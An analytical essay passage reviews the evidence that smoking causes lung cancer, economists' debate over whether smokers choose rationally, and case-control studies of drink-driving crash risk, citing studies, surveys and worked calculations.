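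He also argued that much of the extra evidence for the cigarette theory just repeated the same association. Suppose a gene makes people crave cigarettes and also makes their lungs prone to cancer. People with the strongest version would smoke the most, and those who quit easily would tend to have a weaker one. Heavy smokers would then have the highest cancer rates, and ex-smokers lower ones, even if cigarettes were harmless.

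Some facts seemed to count against the idea that smoking causes lung cancer. If it does, inhaling should raise the risk, yet 61.6 per cent of Doll and Hill's lung cancer patients who smoked said they inhaled, compared with 67.2 per cent of the other smokers. Lung cancer was also rising faster among men than among women, although it was mainly women who had taken up smoking in the previous fifty years.

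Fisher wanted researchers to rule out a genetic explanation before anyone frightened the public, though he didn't claim to have proved it. Doll and Hill had written that they could not envisage a common cause of smoking and lung cancer. Fisher was right that failing to think of an alternative does not rule one out.

Joseph Berkson, another statistician, doubted that smoking could do as many kinds of damage as the cohort studies suggested. Smokers in these studies died more often from a wide range of diseases, and lung cancer made up only about a seventh of the extra deaths that Hammond and Horn found. Berkson suspected that the samples were biased, or that nonsmokers were hardier to begin with.

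### Cornfield's reply

In 1959 Jerome Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* that the excess risk among smokers was too great for an indirect association to explain. Cornfield considered how strong a hidden trait would have to be to produce this excess if smoking did not cause lung cancer.

Suppose the trait multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by r. A share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers have it. If the risk without the trait is 1, the average risk is 1 + p₁(r – 1) among smokers and 1 + p₀(r – 1) among non-smokers. The ratio that researchers observe is then

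R = [1 + p₁(r – 1)] / [1 + p₀(r – 1)].

Solving for p₁ gives

p₁ = R × p₀ + (R – 1)/(r – 1).

Because R and r are both greater than 1, the last term is positive, so p₁ must be more than R times p₀. If smokers have nine times the risk, the trait must be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

If one non-smoker in ten has the trait, more than 90 per cent of smokers must have it to produce a ninefold difference in lung cancer. Even if every smoker has it, it must multiply the risk of the disease by 81. If one non-smoker in nine has it, no trait can explain the difference, however dangerous it is, because more than 100 per cent of smokers would need to have it. The heavy smokers among the British doctors died of lung cancer at about 24 times the rate of the non-smokers, so a trait could explain that difference only if fewer than about one non-smoker in 24 had it.

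The algebra doesn't rule out such a trait, but it sets the conditions the trait would have to meet. Fisher's twin data showed that genes have some influence on smoking, but not that the same genes affect lung cancer, let alone this much. Blood group A, his own example, raises the risk of stomach cancer by only about a fifth. Geneticists have since found variants associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer, so the idea was reasonable to test, but each copy of the best-known variant raises the risk of lung cancer by only about 30 per cent.

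### Trends, inhaling and twins

Genes also change too slowly to explain an epidemic. Among white American men, the death rate from lung cancer rose from 3.8 per 100,000 in 1930 to 31.0 in 1956. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, this trend led scientists to reject Fisher's hypothesis in the 1950s. Fisher had already argued that the rise over time and the gap between smokers and non-smokers need not have the same cause. That is possible, but it requires an unknown gene to explain the gap and another unknown cause to explain the rise, when cigarettes could explain both.

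His point about women overlooked how slowly the disease develops. Reviewing a book that defended the genetic explanation, Peto (1976), in *The Biology of Cancer*, set out the usual model, in which the risk grows as the fourth or fifth power of the time since a person started smoking. Someone who has smoked for 40 years then has 16 to 32 times the risk of someone who has smoked for 20. Cigarettes were rare among men until the First World War and among women until about 30 years later, so in the 1950s men's rates should have been rising faster. Burch (1977), who had written the book, replied in *The Biology of Cancer* that the recorded increases in the two sexes had been remarkably close in time. Better diagnosis could explain some of that pattern, and women's rates climbed steeply in the following decades.

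The difference in inhaling disappeared when Doll and Hill compared the lung cancer patients with all the other patients and allowed for age and sex. In 1958 a reader's letter in The Spectator, *Lung cancer and smoking*, pointed out that a later study of 1,400 patients had found no effect of inhaling in either direction. There was no good evidence that inhaling protected anyone, though it remained odd that it seemed to do no harm.

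A more direct test of Fisher's idea is to compare identical twins where one smokes and the other doesn't. Researchers published such a study in 1996, long after the argument was over, and found more lung cancer among the twins who smoked.

Smoking does cause a wide range of diseases, despite Berkson's doubts. Tobacco smoke contains many substances that reach many organs, and later research confirmed that smoking causes heart disease, chronic lung disease and several cancers besides lung cancer.

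### How the industry kept the question open

Fisher doubted the link as a scientist, though he was also a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers. The cigarette companies had a more obvious interest in casting doubt. In 1953 Wynder and Graham reported that they had painted cigarette tar on the skin of mice for many months and that about half the mice had developed tumours. According to Time's *Medicine*, Graham said the experiments had proved "beyond any doubt" that something in cigarette smoke can produce cancer. The following January the American companies published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promising research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

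The committee usually responded to a new study by asking for a kind of proof that the study could not supply. When Hammond and Horn announced early results in 1955, its chairman replied that they had not established cause and effect, according to *Cause of Lung Cancer*, a newspaper report of the time. The mouse experiments had tested for cause and effect, but only on skin. Clarence Little, who spoke for the committee's scientific board, objected that animals breathing cigarette smoke had not developed the most common human type of lung cancer. Each objection was fair in itself, but because the statistics came from people and the experiments from mice, the committee could always fault one kind of evidence for lacking what the other provided.

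The tobacco company Brown & Williamson stated the purpose of the industry's campaign in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) discusses the historian Robert Proctor's view that cigarette executives had plenty of evidence that smoking caused cancer, while Fisher was merely naive. Fisher's fees do not make his argument wrong, and Cornfield was right to answer it on its merits. But because of the industry's campaign, the amount of public disagreement in 1960 is a poor guide to how open the question was. A coder who relied on newspapers would have badly misjudged the state of the evidence.

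### The reports of 1962 and 1964

Doctors also had to get used to statistics as evidence. *Medicine and the Public* recounts that the British pathologist Ernest Kennaway had pointed to cigarettes in work he published in 1947, but that this carried little weight because his case rested on correlations. By 1962 the Royal College of Physicians in London had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer and bronchitis and probably contributed to coronary disease. It called for higher tobacco taxes and for restrictions on advertising and on smoking in public places.

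The American report, the Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health*, followed in January 1964. The Surgeon General, by then Luther Terry, had let both the tobacco industry and the health organisations strike names from the list of candidates for his committee, so it was hard to accuse the members of prejudging the question. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* traces their reasoning. The 25 case-control studies they reviewed had a combined odds ratio of 5.43, and all but two had found a statistically significant link. In the seven cohort studies, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, with individual studies ranging from 4.9 to 20.2.

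The committee set aside two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no extra deaths among tobacco workers. The studies compared the workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and did not record which workers smoked. Both are good reasons to ignore a study, whatever its result. The committee concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men and that the more limited evidence for women suggested the same.

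### Fifty years of British doctors

The early studies badly underestimated the harm, because few people in the 1950s had smoked cigarettes heavily all their adult lives. Doll and colleagues followed 34,439 of the male doctors until 2001, by which time more than 25,000 had died. Smokers in their seventies and eighties died at only 1.16 times the rate of non-smokers of the same age in the 1950s, but at 2.83 times the rate by the 1990s. Non-smokers were living longer thanks to better medicine, but smokers, who had started younger and smoked more than earlier smokers, had gained almost nothing.

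Among the doctors born between 1900 and 1930, those who kept smoking cigarettes died about 10 years earlier on average than those who had never smoked. For men born in the 1920s, the chance of dying between the ages of 35 and 69 was 43 per cent for smokers and 15 per cent for non-smokers. Doll and colleagues estimated that smoking killed between half and two thirds of those who kept smoking. Between the ages of 35 and 84, 218 of the continuing smokers died of lung cancer, compared with about 14 expected at non-smokers' rates.

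Some of the extra deaths among smokers had other causes. Smokers drank more than non-smokers and had more fatal accidents, which cigarettes seldom cause. But accidents, injuries and poisonings made up less than 3 per cent of the extra deaths, and smokers and non-smokers hardly differed in weight or blood pressure.

The doctors also provide the best evidence on whether harm falls when people change their behaviour. Men who stopped smoking at 60 gained about 3 years of life compared with those who carried on. Stopping at 50 gained about 6 years, at 40 about 9, and at 30 about 10, which is nearly all the years lost by those who kept smoking. These figures may be a little low, because some men stopped only when they were already ill. A large share of the doctors who smoked in 1951 gave up in the next few decades, after their profession had accepted that cigarettes caused lung cancer. This weakens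 an objection Fisher could have made, that the men who stopped were different from those who carried on. It is hard to see why a gene for both smoking and cancer would have lost its effect on smoking in so many of them just then.

Newer studies agree closely. *Tobacco smoking and all-cause mortality in a large Australian cohort study* found that smokers of both sexes died at about three times the rate of people who had never smoked, and about 10 years earlier, after allowing for income, education, alcohol and weight. *Associations between tobacco smoking and mortality* (Vallée, 2025) found that in a large British sample the risk of death again rose with the amount smoked, and the relative risks were similar for men and women. Doll and colleagues expected about a billion deaths from tobacco this century unless very large numbers of people stopped smoking.

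Smoking has become much less common in rich countries. In the United States, 42 per cent of adults smoked in the mid-1960s and 9 per cent in 2025, according to ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026). The Office for National Statistics' *Adult smoking habits in the UK* gives 9.8 per cent for British adults in 2025, down from 20.2 per cent in 2011. Lung cancer deaths have also fallen, after the expected delay. The death rate among American men peaked around 1990, a generation after smoking began to decline, and has since fallen by more than half. Better treatment can explain only part of that fall, because for most of the period few patients survived the disease for long.

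## Smoking: were smokers mistaken by their own standards?

A smoker who knows that cigarettes may shorten his life by ten years, and would still rather smoke, is not mistaken by his own standards. We can't tell from death rates how many smokers are like him. We need evidence about what smokers know, what they want and whether they can act on what they want. Economists have argued over this evidence since the 1980s, and their argument has affected how the American government evaluates its tobacco rules.

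### The case for rational smoking

Economists usually assume that people buy things because they expect to be better off with them. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argued that this is usually true even of addiction, which seems like an exception. In their model, a person's satisfaction depends on how much he smokes now, c, on his other spending, and on a stock S that measures how much he has smoked in the past. The stock grows as he smokes and wears off at a rate w, so dS/dt = c – wS.

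Past smoking makes a smoker worse off however much he smokes now, because his health suffers and the same number of cigarettes satisfies him less. It also raises the enjoyment he gets from one more cigarette. Someone who has never smoked gains little from a cigarette, while someone who has smoked for years feels bad without one and much better with it.

A rational addict foresees both effects. He counts the full price of a cigarette as the shop price plus the value of the future harm, and he smokes as long as the enjoyment is worth that price. He becomes addicted if past smoking raises his enjoyment of the next cigarette by more than it raises the full price. When the addiction is strong, his smoking dwindles to nothing if his stock of past smoking is below a critical level, and climbs to a high, steady level if it is above. The stress of a divorce or a war can push him above the critical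 level, and he may keep smoking after the stress has ended.

Much of what looks irrational about smokers is consistent with the model. In the model, they quit abruptly because the long-term gain outweighs the short, sharp loss. Their failed attempts to quit may be experiments with different methods. Becker and Murphy compared smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. Both will act when they find a way to make the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Addicts may well be unhappy, since unhappiness often leads to addiction, but on this view they would be even unhappier without the habit.

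Becker and Murphy call their concept of rationality weak because it allows a person to care hardly at all about the future. A boy of 17 who gives almost no weight to his life at 60 can be a rational smoker. His smoking is also not a mistake by his own standards, as long as he knows the facts and keeps to his plans.

Some evidence suggests that smokers look ahead. If they do, they should cut down when they learn that cigarettes will soon cost more, because a habit is worth less if it will be more expensive to keep up. Gruber and Köszegi's *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001) tested this with tax rises that American states had passed but not yet put into effect. It used birth certificates, which recorded whether mothers smoked and provided about four million reports a year. Mothers smoked less once a state had announced a rise, so smokers cannot be ignoring the future altogether. They may still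 differ in how much they consider it. Chaloupka's *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) found that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly than older and better educated ones.

### What smokers know about the risk

If smokers underestimated the danger, many of them would be acting on a false belief. But in a national survey of 3,119 people, the economist Viscusi (*Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?*, 1990) found that smokers and non-smokers both greatly overestimated the risk of lung cancer from smoking, and that people who put the risk higher were less likely to smoke. Viscusi and Hakes (*Risk Beliefs and Smoking Behavior*, 2008) found that people also overestimated the risk of death and the years of life lost. Taken at face value, these findings imply that more people would smoke if everyone knew the true risks.

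One of Viscusi and Hakes's results fits poorly with that conclusion. Better educated smokers had lower and more accurate estimates of the risk, yet better educated people were less likely to smoke. Education changes more than the accuracy of people's beliefs, so this doesn't refute Viscusi, but it isn't evidence that well-informed people take up cigarettes.

The result also depends on how researchers measure beliefs. Suppose someone thinks that 40 in 100 smokers and 20 in 100 non-smokers will get lung cancer. Both figures are far too high, but they imply that smoking only doubles the risk, whereas the early cohort studies found that it multiplied the risk about tenfold. This person overestimates a smoker's chance of getting lung cancer but underestimates how many times higher it is than a non-smoker's. Jon Krosnick and Neil Malhotra studied this measurement problem in interviews with more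 than 13,000 American adults. According to the Association of American Universities, they think perceptions of the link between smoking and disease may help explain why people still start smoking and why many don't try to quit.

The psychologist Paul Slovic replied to Viscusi that someone can know that smoking kills and still misjudge what it will do to him. *Comparing the Experience of Regret and Its Predictors Among Smokers* (Sansone, Fong and colleagues, 2013) summarises his argument that smokers may underestimate their personal risk or expect to quit before any harm is done. Slovic later helped to run an American survey that asked smokers how they had begun. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) reports that most had started without thinking much about it or about their future health, and that more than half had not considered how long they would go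 on. The smokers were often recalling events from decades earlier, though, and those who regret the habit may prefer to remember that they started without thinking.

The ages at which people start smoking support Slovic's view. In a report for the US health department, Cutler, Jessup and colleagues note that 87 per cent of first cigarette use occurs by 18 and 98 per cent by 26. Most beginners don't like the taste. They smoke to look older, to fit in or out of curiosity, and almost nobody takes up the habit once those motives fade. If informed adults found cigarettes worth the money and the health risks, some of them should be starting.

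Young smokers are also bad at predicting whether they will quit. Among American high school seniors who smoked daily, 55 per cent said that they would not be smoking in five years, but only 24 per cent of that group had quit by then. Gruber and Köszegi give older figures for seniors who smoked more than a packet a day. Five years later, 74 per cent of those who had expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72 per cent of those who had expected to carry on, so their expectations did not predict what they would do. Such a student may overestimate the danger of lung cancer and still be seriously mistaken about addiction.

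Adults make a similar mistake. Cutler and colleagues cite a survey in which 63 per cent of daily smokers thought they would be somewhat or very likely to succeed if they tried to quit in the next six months. Only 5 to 10 per cent of attempts succeed.

### Quitting tomorrow

Gruber and Köszegi kept most of Becker and Murphy's model but changed how the smoker weighs the future. They used a simpler relative of the hyperbolic discounting that Evans and colleagues built into their program. If U is a person's satisfaction in each period, then at time t he tries to maximise

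U<sub>t</sub> + β(δU<sub>t+1</sub> + δ²U<sub>t+2</sub> + δ³U<sub>t+3</sub> + …).

The ordinary discount factor δ gives each period a little less weight than the one before. The extra factor β applies equally to all future periods. If β is 1, the person is consistent over time, as in Becker and Murphy's model. If β is less than 1, he is *present-biased* and will see his plans for next week differently when that week arrives.

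Suppose quitting causes a smoker 50 units of discomfort on the day he quits, and each day of smoking does him 1 unit of harm later in life. For simplicity, let δ = 1 and β = 0.9.

- If he quits today, the cost is 50, all of it now.
- If he quits tomorrow, the cost is the 50 units of discomfort and 1 unit of harm from smoking today. Both lie in the future, so they count as 0.9 × 51 = 45.9.
- If he never quits and has 10,000 days to live, the cost is 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000.

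Quitting tomorrow looks best, so he smokes today and sincerely plans to stop. The next day he faces the same figures and makes the same plan. After a year he has done himself 365 units of harm to avoid 50 units of discomfort, though each day he wanted to stop the next day. If β were 1, he would have compared 50 with 51 and quit at once.

This smoker is naive. A sophisticated one, who foresees that he will change his mind, would accept a delay of up to five days. He would put the burden of a six-day delay at 0.9 × 56 = 50.4, so he would rather quit today than wait that long. He might also look for ways to hold himself to his plan. Gruber and Köszegi describe smokers who bet with friends that they would quit, and a study whose subjects tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette over their daily limit. A consistent person would generally have no use for such devices, because making cigarettes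 less pleasant doesn't help someone who already acts on his plans.

Failed attempts to quit also suggest present bias. By 1993, 38 million of America's 46 million smokers had tried to stop, and the average smoker tried about every eight and a half months. More than half of serious attempts failed within a week. Becker and Murphy can still explain these attempts as experiments, but Gruber and Köszegi found it implausible that people would learn so slowly.

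Gruber and Köszegi admitted that they had not proved their case. Both consistent and present-biased smokers would cut down before an announced tax rise, and the data were too imprecise to separate the two models. But the models imply very different taxes. If smokers are consistent, a tax should cover only their harm to others. Gruber and Köszegi put smokers' harm to themselves at $30.45 a packet in lost years of life, about 100 times the usual estimates of the harm to others. Even a mild present bias, with β at 0.9 from one month to the next, would justify an extra tax of at least a dollar a packet.

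That calculation treats the smoker's long-run preferences as his real ones, even though his conflicting desire for a cigarette now is also his own. The own-standards test also gives priority to the long-run preferences, because it assumes full self-control.

### Regret

Several surveys have asked smokers whether they wish they had never started. The best known, *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (2004), is based on telephone interviews with more than 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia. Sansone and colleagues used the same wording with 9,738 smokers in four Asian countries, and Nayak and colleagues used different wording with 1,331 American smokers.

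| Place and year | Wording | Share expressing regret |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, US, Britain and Australia, 2002 | "If you had to do it over again, you would not have started smoking" (agree or disagree) | About 90% in each |
| Thailand, 2005 | Same | 92.6% |
| South Korea, 2005 | Same | 86.5% |
| Malaysia, 2005 | Same | 77.1% |
| China, 2006 | Same | 74.3% |
| United States, 2014 | "If you had it to do over again, would you start smoking cigarettes?" (yes, no or don't know) | 71.5% |

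The lower American figure in 2014 is probably due largely to how the question was asked. The earlier surveys gave people a statement to agree with, and some people agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. Nayak and colleagues used a web panel and offered "don't know" as an answer, which about 21 per cent chose. Only about 8 per cent said they would start again. Of those who gave a definite answer, about 90 per cent again expressed regret.

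Social pressure might lead even contented smokers to say they regret smoking. In the Asian surveys, 91.9 per cent of smokers who strongly agreed that people important to them thought they shouldn't smoke expressed regret, compared with 56.2 per cent of those who disagreed. Disapproval still predicted regret after Sansone and colleagues allowed for health worries, past attempts to quit and other differences.

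Smokers who face disapproval may say they regret smoking because others want to hear it, or their family's objections may make them think harder about a real danger. But disapproval can't account for all the regret. Only 29.8 per cent of Malaysian smokers thought society disapproved of smoking, but 77.1 per cent regretted starting. More than half of the smokers who felt no disapproval from people close to them also regretted it.

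Expressing regret also takes little effort. Thailand had the most regret of the eight countries, but only 21.1 per cent of its smokers planned to quit within six months, and regret there was barely related to such plans. *Factors Associated with Quit Intentions among Adult Smokers in South Korea* reports a 2020 survey in which 66.4 per cent intended to quit at some point and 35.4 per cent within six months. A present-biased smoker would give these answers, but so would someone who was being polite. Attempts to quit are harder to explain as politeness. Cutler and colleagues report that, in a 2010 survey, 52 per cent of American smokers had tried to quit in the past year and only 6 per cent had recently succeeded.

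The surveys ask about starting, and a person can regret starting without being wrong to continue. Cutler and colleagues therefore divide smokers into three groups. The first chose rationally both to start and to continue. The second became addicted by accident but now sensibly weighs the drawbacks of quitting. The third also started by accident, but continues because of present bias or false beliefs. Cutler and colleagues expect the first group to be very small, but a smoker's regret about starting does not show whether they belong to the second group or the third.

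The smokers who report no regret are the most likely to belong to the first group. In Nayak and colleagues' survey, 24.5 per cent of them called themselves very addicted, compared with 49.7 per cent of those with regrets, and they were more likely to have given some thought to starting. Some probably like smoking enough to accept the risk. The men interviewed for *Characteristics of Hardcore Male Smokers in Taiwan* valued it as a way to talk business with a superior or feel close to friends, and one said he ignored the dirty looks he got in the street.

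But the smokers without regrets thought less about the danger. Only 14.9 per cent of them thought a lot about how smoking affected their health, compared with 48.3 per cent of those with regrets. On average they rated their own risk of lung cancer slightly below that of other smokers their age. Some may have been right, because they smoked less. Others may have adjusted their beliefs to justify the habit, and they would be mistaken by their own standards without knowing it. So the 8 per cent is an uncertain guide to how many smokers are both informed and content, and some of the 21 per cent who didn't know may belong in that group.

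### The dispute over lost pleasure

American agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of major new rules, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco, has had to take a position on whether smokers choose well. In 2011 it analysed a plan to put graphic warnings on cigarette packets, and discounted the health gains from quitting by half or more to allow for the enjoyment that quitters would lose. Ashley and colleagues later put this discount anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent.

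Chaloupka, who had tested the rational addiction model in 1990, was among the economists who objected. He and his colleagues argued in 2015 that the FDA should subtract nothing for the lost pleasure of people who became regular smokers as minors, because those smokers had never made an informed choice. They thought the loss was too uncertain to quantify for people who started as adults. Some critics doubt that smokers would lose much pleasure. The Conversation's *On the pleasure of smoking* sarcastically invites readers to look for it in airport smoking rooms.

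Cutler and colleagues disagreed with both sides. Someone who became addicted at 15 may truly miss cigarettes at 40, even if starting was foolish, because the habit has changed his tastes. But present bias and false beliefs inflate what he pays for cigarettes, so it is a poor measure of what he would lose by quitting. They therefore looked for smokers who were more likely to be choosing well and used their behaviour as a benchmark. One version used smokers who wait more than half an hour after waking to smoke, a common sign that someone is not dependent. Another used college graduates aged 30 to 45, who grew up when the risks were well known.

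One of their calculations, for a smoker of 35, shows how the method works.

1. Quitting brings a lifetime health gain worth $669,400, which means that each packet costs $80 in health as well as $5.43 in money.
2. Non-dependent smokers get through 152 packets a year, compared with 327 for dependent ones.
3. Judging by how smokers respond to prices, a packet would have to cost about $14 less before the non-dependent smokers would smoke 327. At that level they must value a packet at just under $72.
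4. A dependent smoker who quits therefore loses about $23,400 worth of satisfaction in the first year, or between 3 and 4 per cent of the health gain.

If the loss ends when withdrawal does, the offset stays at 3 to 4 per cent of the health gain. If a quarter of the loss continues for life, the offset is 20 to 25 per cent. If all of it continued, the offset would be well over half by the same arithmetic, so the answer depends mainly on how soon former smokers stop missing cigarettes. Cutler and colleagues think most soon do. Withdrawal symptoms are worst in the first month and largely gone within a year, and they account for half to three quarters of the loss, according to a separate estimate.

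Some evidence suggests that smokers who quit suffer a lasting loss. People who inherit Huntington's disease rarely reach old age, so smoking shortens their lives by less. Cutler and colleagues cite a study of people at risk who took a genetic test. Among those who had ever smoked, the smoking rate was 69 per cent higher in those who learned they had the disease than in those who learned they didn't. This suggests that smokers get something from cigarettes besides relief from withdrawal, although bad news may also lead people to smoke.

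The benchmark is a normative assumption, like the ones a value learner needs. Lighter smokers may like cigarettes less, in which case the difference between 152 and 327 packets partly reflects taste. The graduates are not clearly content with their choice either, since half of the benchmark smokers aged 30 to 45 said they were seriously considering quitting within six months. The method is more convincing for people whom a rule deters from ever starting. Cutler and colleagues subtract nothing for them, because they have no withdrawal to suffer and no acquired taste to miss.

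### How many smokers have to be mistaken

The value of a policy depends on who stops smoking because of it. Let the health gain from quitting be 100 for everyone. Suppose that a mistaken smoker loses 20 in pleasure, which is near the top of Cutler and colleagues' range, and that an informed, contented smoker loses 120, since he wouldn't smoke unless it was worth more to him than his health. If a share m of those who quit were mistaken, the average benefit is

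80m – 20(1 – m) = 100m – 20.

If 90 per cent were mistaken, the policy gains 70 for each person who quits, and if half were, it gains 30. Below 20 per cent, it does more harm than good. If contented smokers lost 300 instead of 120, the policy would break even only if about 71 per cent were mistaken. These figures are invented, but they show why the FDA and its critics could agree about the health gain and still disagree about the rule.

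The relevant share is the one among people who quit, which differs from one policy to another. A warning label mainly affects smokers who already half want to stop, while a ban affects everyone. Making cigarettes more expensive or harder to buy affects contented smokers too, including those who carry on. Cutler and colleagues estimate that a rule of this kind that cut demand by a tenth would cost each continuing smoker about $400 a year.

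The disagreement is therefore sharpest over whether to abolish the tobacco industry. In one online debate, a critic complained that abolitionists leave the enjoyment of smoking out of their calculations. He also suspected that stigma inflates the share of smokers who say they want to quit, and asked why addiction should justify overruling smokers when nobody overrules people who go on dangerous hikes. A defender of abolition replied that few policies could pass if they had to harm nobody. The defender also argued that nobody can tell in advance which teenagers will become contented smokers, so letting those few discover cigarettes means letting many others become trapped.

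The defender proposed a thought experiment that closely resembles the own-standards test, in which a magic wand removes a smoker's addiction and leaves him sure that he could stop at any time without cravings. The defender argued that abolition clearly harms only those who would then go back to smoking and be happier for it. The critic asked what the wand would remove, since erasing the memory of the pleasure could give a different answer from only adding a moment's thought before each cigarette. The defender conceded that the size of each group was speculative.

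### Which smokers the verdict fits

Smokers who have tried to quit and failed are most clearly mistaken by their own standards, because they know the danger and have acted on a wish to stop. Most people who started in their teens expecting to stop within a few years were also mistaken, because they underestimated addiction even if they understood the cancer risk. Many smokers in 1950 made a simpler mistake, since they had little idea of the risk. British doctors gave up in large numbers once their profession had accepted the evidence, which suggests that many other smokers would have quit if they had known the same facts.

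Some people started smoking by accident and now find that quitting would be harder than it is worth. The verdict that they were mistaken by their own standards is right about their first cigarettes but may be wrong about the ones they smoke today. The verdict doesn't fit the minority who know the risk, could stop and prefer to smoke. It also doesn't clearly fit the 17-year-old who knows the facts but cares little about life at 60.

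Step 3 of the coding sheet records harm to smokers themselves, through false beliefs and weak will. The outcome is "vindicated" because the evidence on the other steps is strong and too few smokers knowingly accept the harm to make the verdict only partly right.

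## Drink-driving: from tolerated habit to serious offence

Unlike smoking, which stayed legal while people came to condemn it, drink-driving was already illegal, at least on paper. Britain's law against drunkenness on the road goes back to the Licensing Act of 1872, which, as Mensa's *The dawn of the breathalyser* (2024) points out, is older than the motor car. The danger was also known early. Drug Policy Facts, a reference site, quotes a 1904 report of 25 fatal crashes of "automobile wagons" in which 19 of the drivers had drunk alcohol within the previous hour. Whether drink-driving counts as a once-accepted choice therefore depends on how police, juries and drivers treated it in practice.

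### Was drink-driving ever accepted?

For much of the twentieth century, British law punished only drivers who were plainly drunk. Between the wars, a group of scientists tried to persuade the public that alcohol impairs driving long before a person looks drunk, but two government ministries blocked their proposals. An Act of 1960 still defined the offence as being "unfit to drive through drink or drugs", and an Act of 1962 let courts consider blood tests without setting a limit. Ross (1981), in *Deterrence of the Drinking Driver*, reports that drivers with very high readings had a good chance of acquittal, partly because the offence was so vague and partly because jurors sympathised with them. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1967), the police could not require a blood test until October 1967, even from a driver who had been in an accident.

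In a September 1967 survey, 60 per cent of drivers admitted to drinking and driving, and 49 per cent of those who drank in pubs said they went home by car.

The Road Safety Act, which came into force the following month, made it an offence to drive with more than 80 mg of alcohol in 100 ml of blood. Researchers usually give *blood alcohol concentration* (BAC) in grams per 100 ml, so this limit is 0.08. The government had also wanted the police to test drivers at random, but gave up the idea after protests about civil liberties. The police then used their new powers so sparingly that the government had to throw away hundreds of thousands of expired breath-testing devices. Judges acquitted drivers on technicalities. One court ruled that the police could not ask a man they had chased to his home for a breath test, because he had stopped being a driver when he got there. As late as 1975, motoring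 clubs and local politicians protested when the chief constable of Cheshire told his officers to test every driver they lawfully could at night.

Drink-driving in Britain before 1967 therefore counts as an accepted choice if it is defined as driving after several drinks. People disapproved of driving while helplessly drunk, so a coder who defined drink-driving that way would conclude that it was never accepted.

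### How researchers measured the risk

The number of drunk drivers in crashes is weak evidence that drinking causes crashes unless we also know how many drunk drivers get home safely. Researchers therefore used the same case-control design as Doll and Hill, with drivers in crashes as the cases and other drivers on the road as the comparison group.

Richard Holcomb published an early study of alcohol and crashes in 1938. He compared 270 drivers injured in crashes in Evanston, Illinois, with about 1,750 drivers in the city's ordinary traffic. Nearly half of the injured drivers had been drinking, compared with about one in eight of the others. But Holcomb had not matched his comparison drivers to the times and places of the crashes. Crashes cluster late at night, when more people have been drinking and the roads are more dangerous for everyone.

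Robert Borkenstein of Indiana University addressed this problem in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1962 and 1963. His team tested 5,985 drivers in crashes and about 7,500 others stopped at the places and times of earlier accidents. According to expert testimony to Canada's Parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca, a driver's risk of causing an accident is about twice that of a sober driver at a blood alcohol level of 0.06, three times at 0.08 and 25 times at 0.15.

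Later studies matched drivers more closely. *Crash risk of alcohol impaired driving*, by Compton, Blomberg and colleagues, describes a study in California and Florida. Researchers returned to the site of each crash a week later, at the same hour, and sampled two drivers for every driver in the crash. The American road-safety agency NHTSA repeated this design in Virginia Beach and also matched the direction of travel. *Grand Rapids Effects Revisited*, by the German team of Krüger, Kazenwadel and Vollrath, compares drivers who had caused crashes with drivers from a large roadside survey.

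| Study | Drivers in crashes | Comparison drivers | Risk near 0.05 | Risk near 0.08 | Risk near 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Rapids, 1962–63 | 5,985 | about 7,500 | 2 (at 0.06) | 3 | 25 |
| Northern Bavaria, early 1990s | 1,968 | about 9,000 | 1 | 3.5 just below, 10 just above | 25 |
| California and Florida, 1990s | 4,919 | 10,066 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 22 |
| Virginia Beach, published 2015 | 3,353 | 6,868 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 12 |

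(A sober driver's risk is 1.)

The Virginia Beach figure for 0.15 is probably too low. The researchers left out drivers who were too drunk to give informed consent, and 86 per cent of eligible drivers in crashes gave a breath sample, compared with 93 per cent of those not in crashes. If some drivers refused because they had been drinking, the study missed more drunk drivers in crashes than in ordinary traffic.

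Most of those crashes were also minor. Only 15 of the 2,682 killed anyone, and alcohol raises the risk of serious crashes more. DRUID, a European project summarised in *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Lacey, Kelley-Baker and colleagues, 2016), compared drivers killed or seriously injured with drivers on the road in nine countries. It put the risk at 2 to 10 times a sober driver's for BACs between 0.05 and 0.08, 5 to 30 times between 0.08 and 0.12, and 20 to 200 times above that. The ranges are wide because the estimates varied between countries and some rested on few drivers. *Interaction of marijuana and alcohol on fatal motor vehicle crash risk*, an American study of fatal crashes, put the odds at 2.7 times a sober driver's for BACs from 0.01 to 0.07 and 58 times for 0.08 and above.

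### The dip at low concentrations

In the Grand Rapids study, drivers with a little alcohol in their blood seemed to crash less often than sober ones. The difference was small, and *Alcohol and road accidents* (Allsop, 1966) found the evidence at these levels statistically weak. But *Alcohol, Drugs, and Crash Responsibility* (Voas, Romano and Camp, 2016) notes that several later studies found the same pattern at blood alcohol concentrations of 0.01 to 0.03, so chance is a poor explanation.

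Paul Hurst reanalysed the Grand Rapids data and grouped the drivers by how often they said they drank. Within each group, crash risk rose with blood alcohol concentration (BAC), and the dip in risk at low BACs disappeared. The dip had arisen because frequent drinkers had fewer crashes when sober than people who rarely drank, and also made up most of the drivers with low BACs.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose frequent drinkers have 1 crash per million miles when sober and occasional drinkers have 2, and a single drink raises both rates by a tenth, to 1.1 and 2.2. If the two groups drive equal shares of the sober miles, the average sober rate is 1.5. If frequent drinkers drive 90 per cent of the miles after one drink, the average rate for those miles is

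0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.21.

The drink seems to have cut the risk by about a fifth, although it raised it for everyone.

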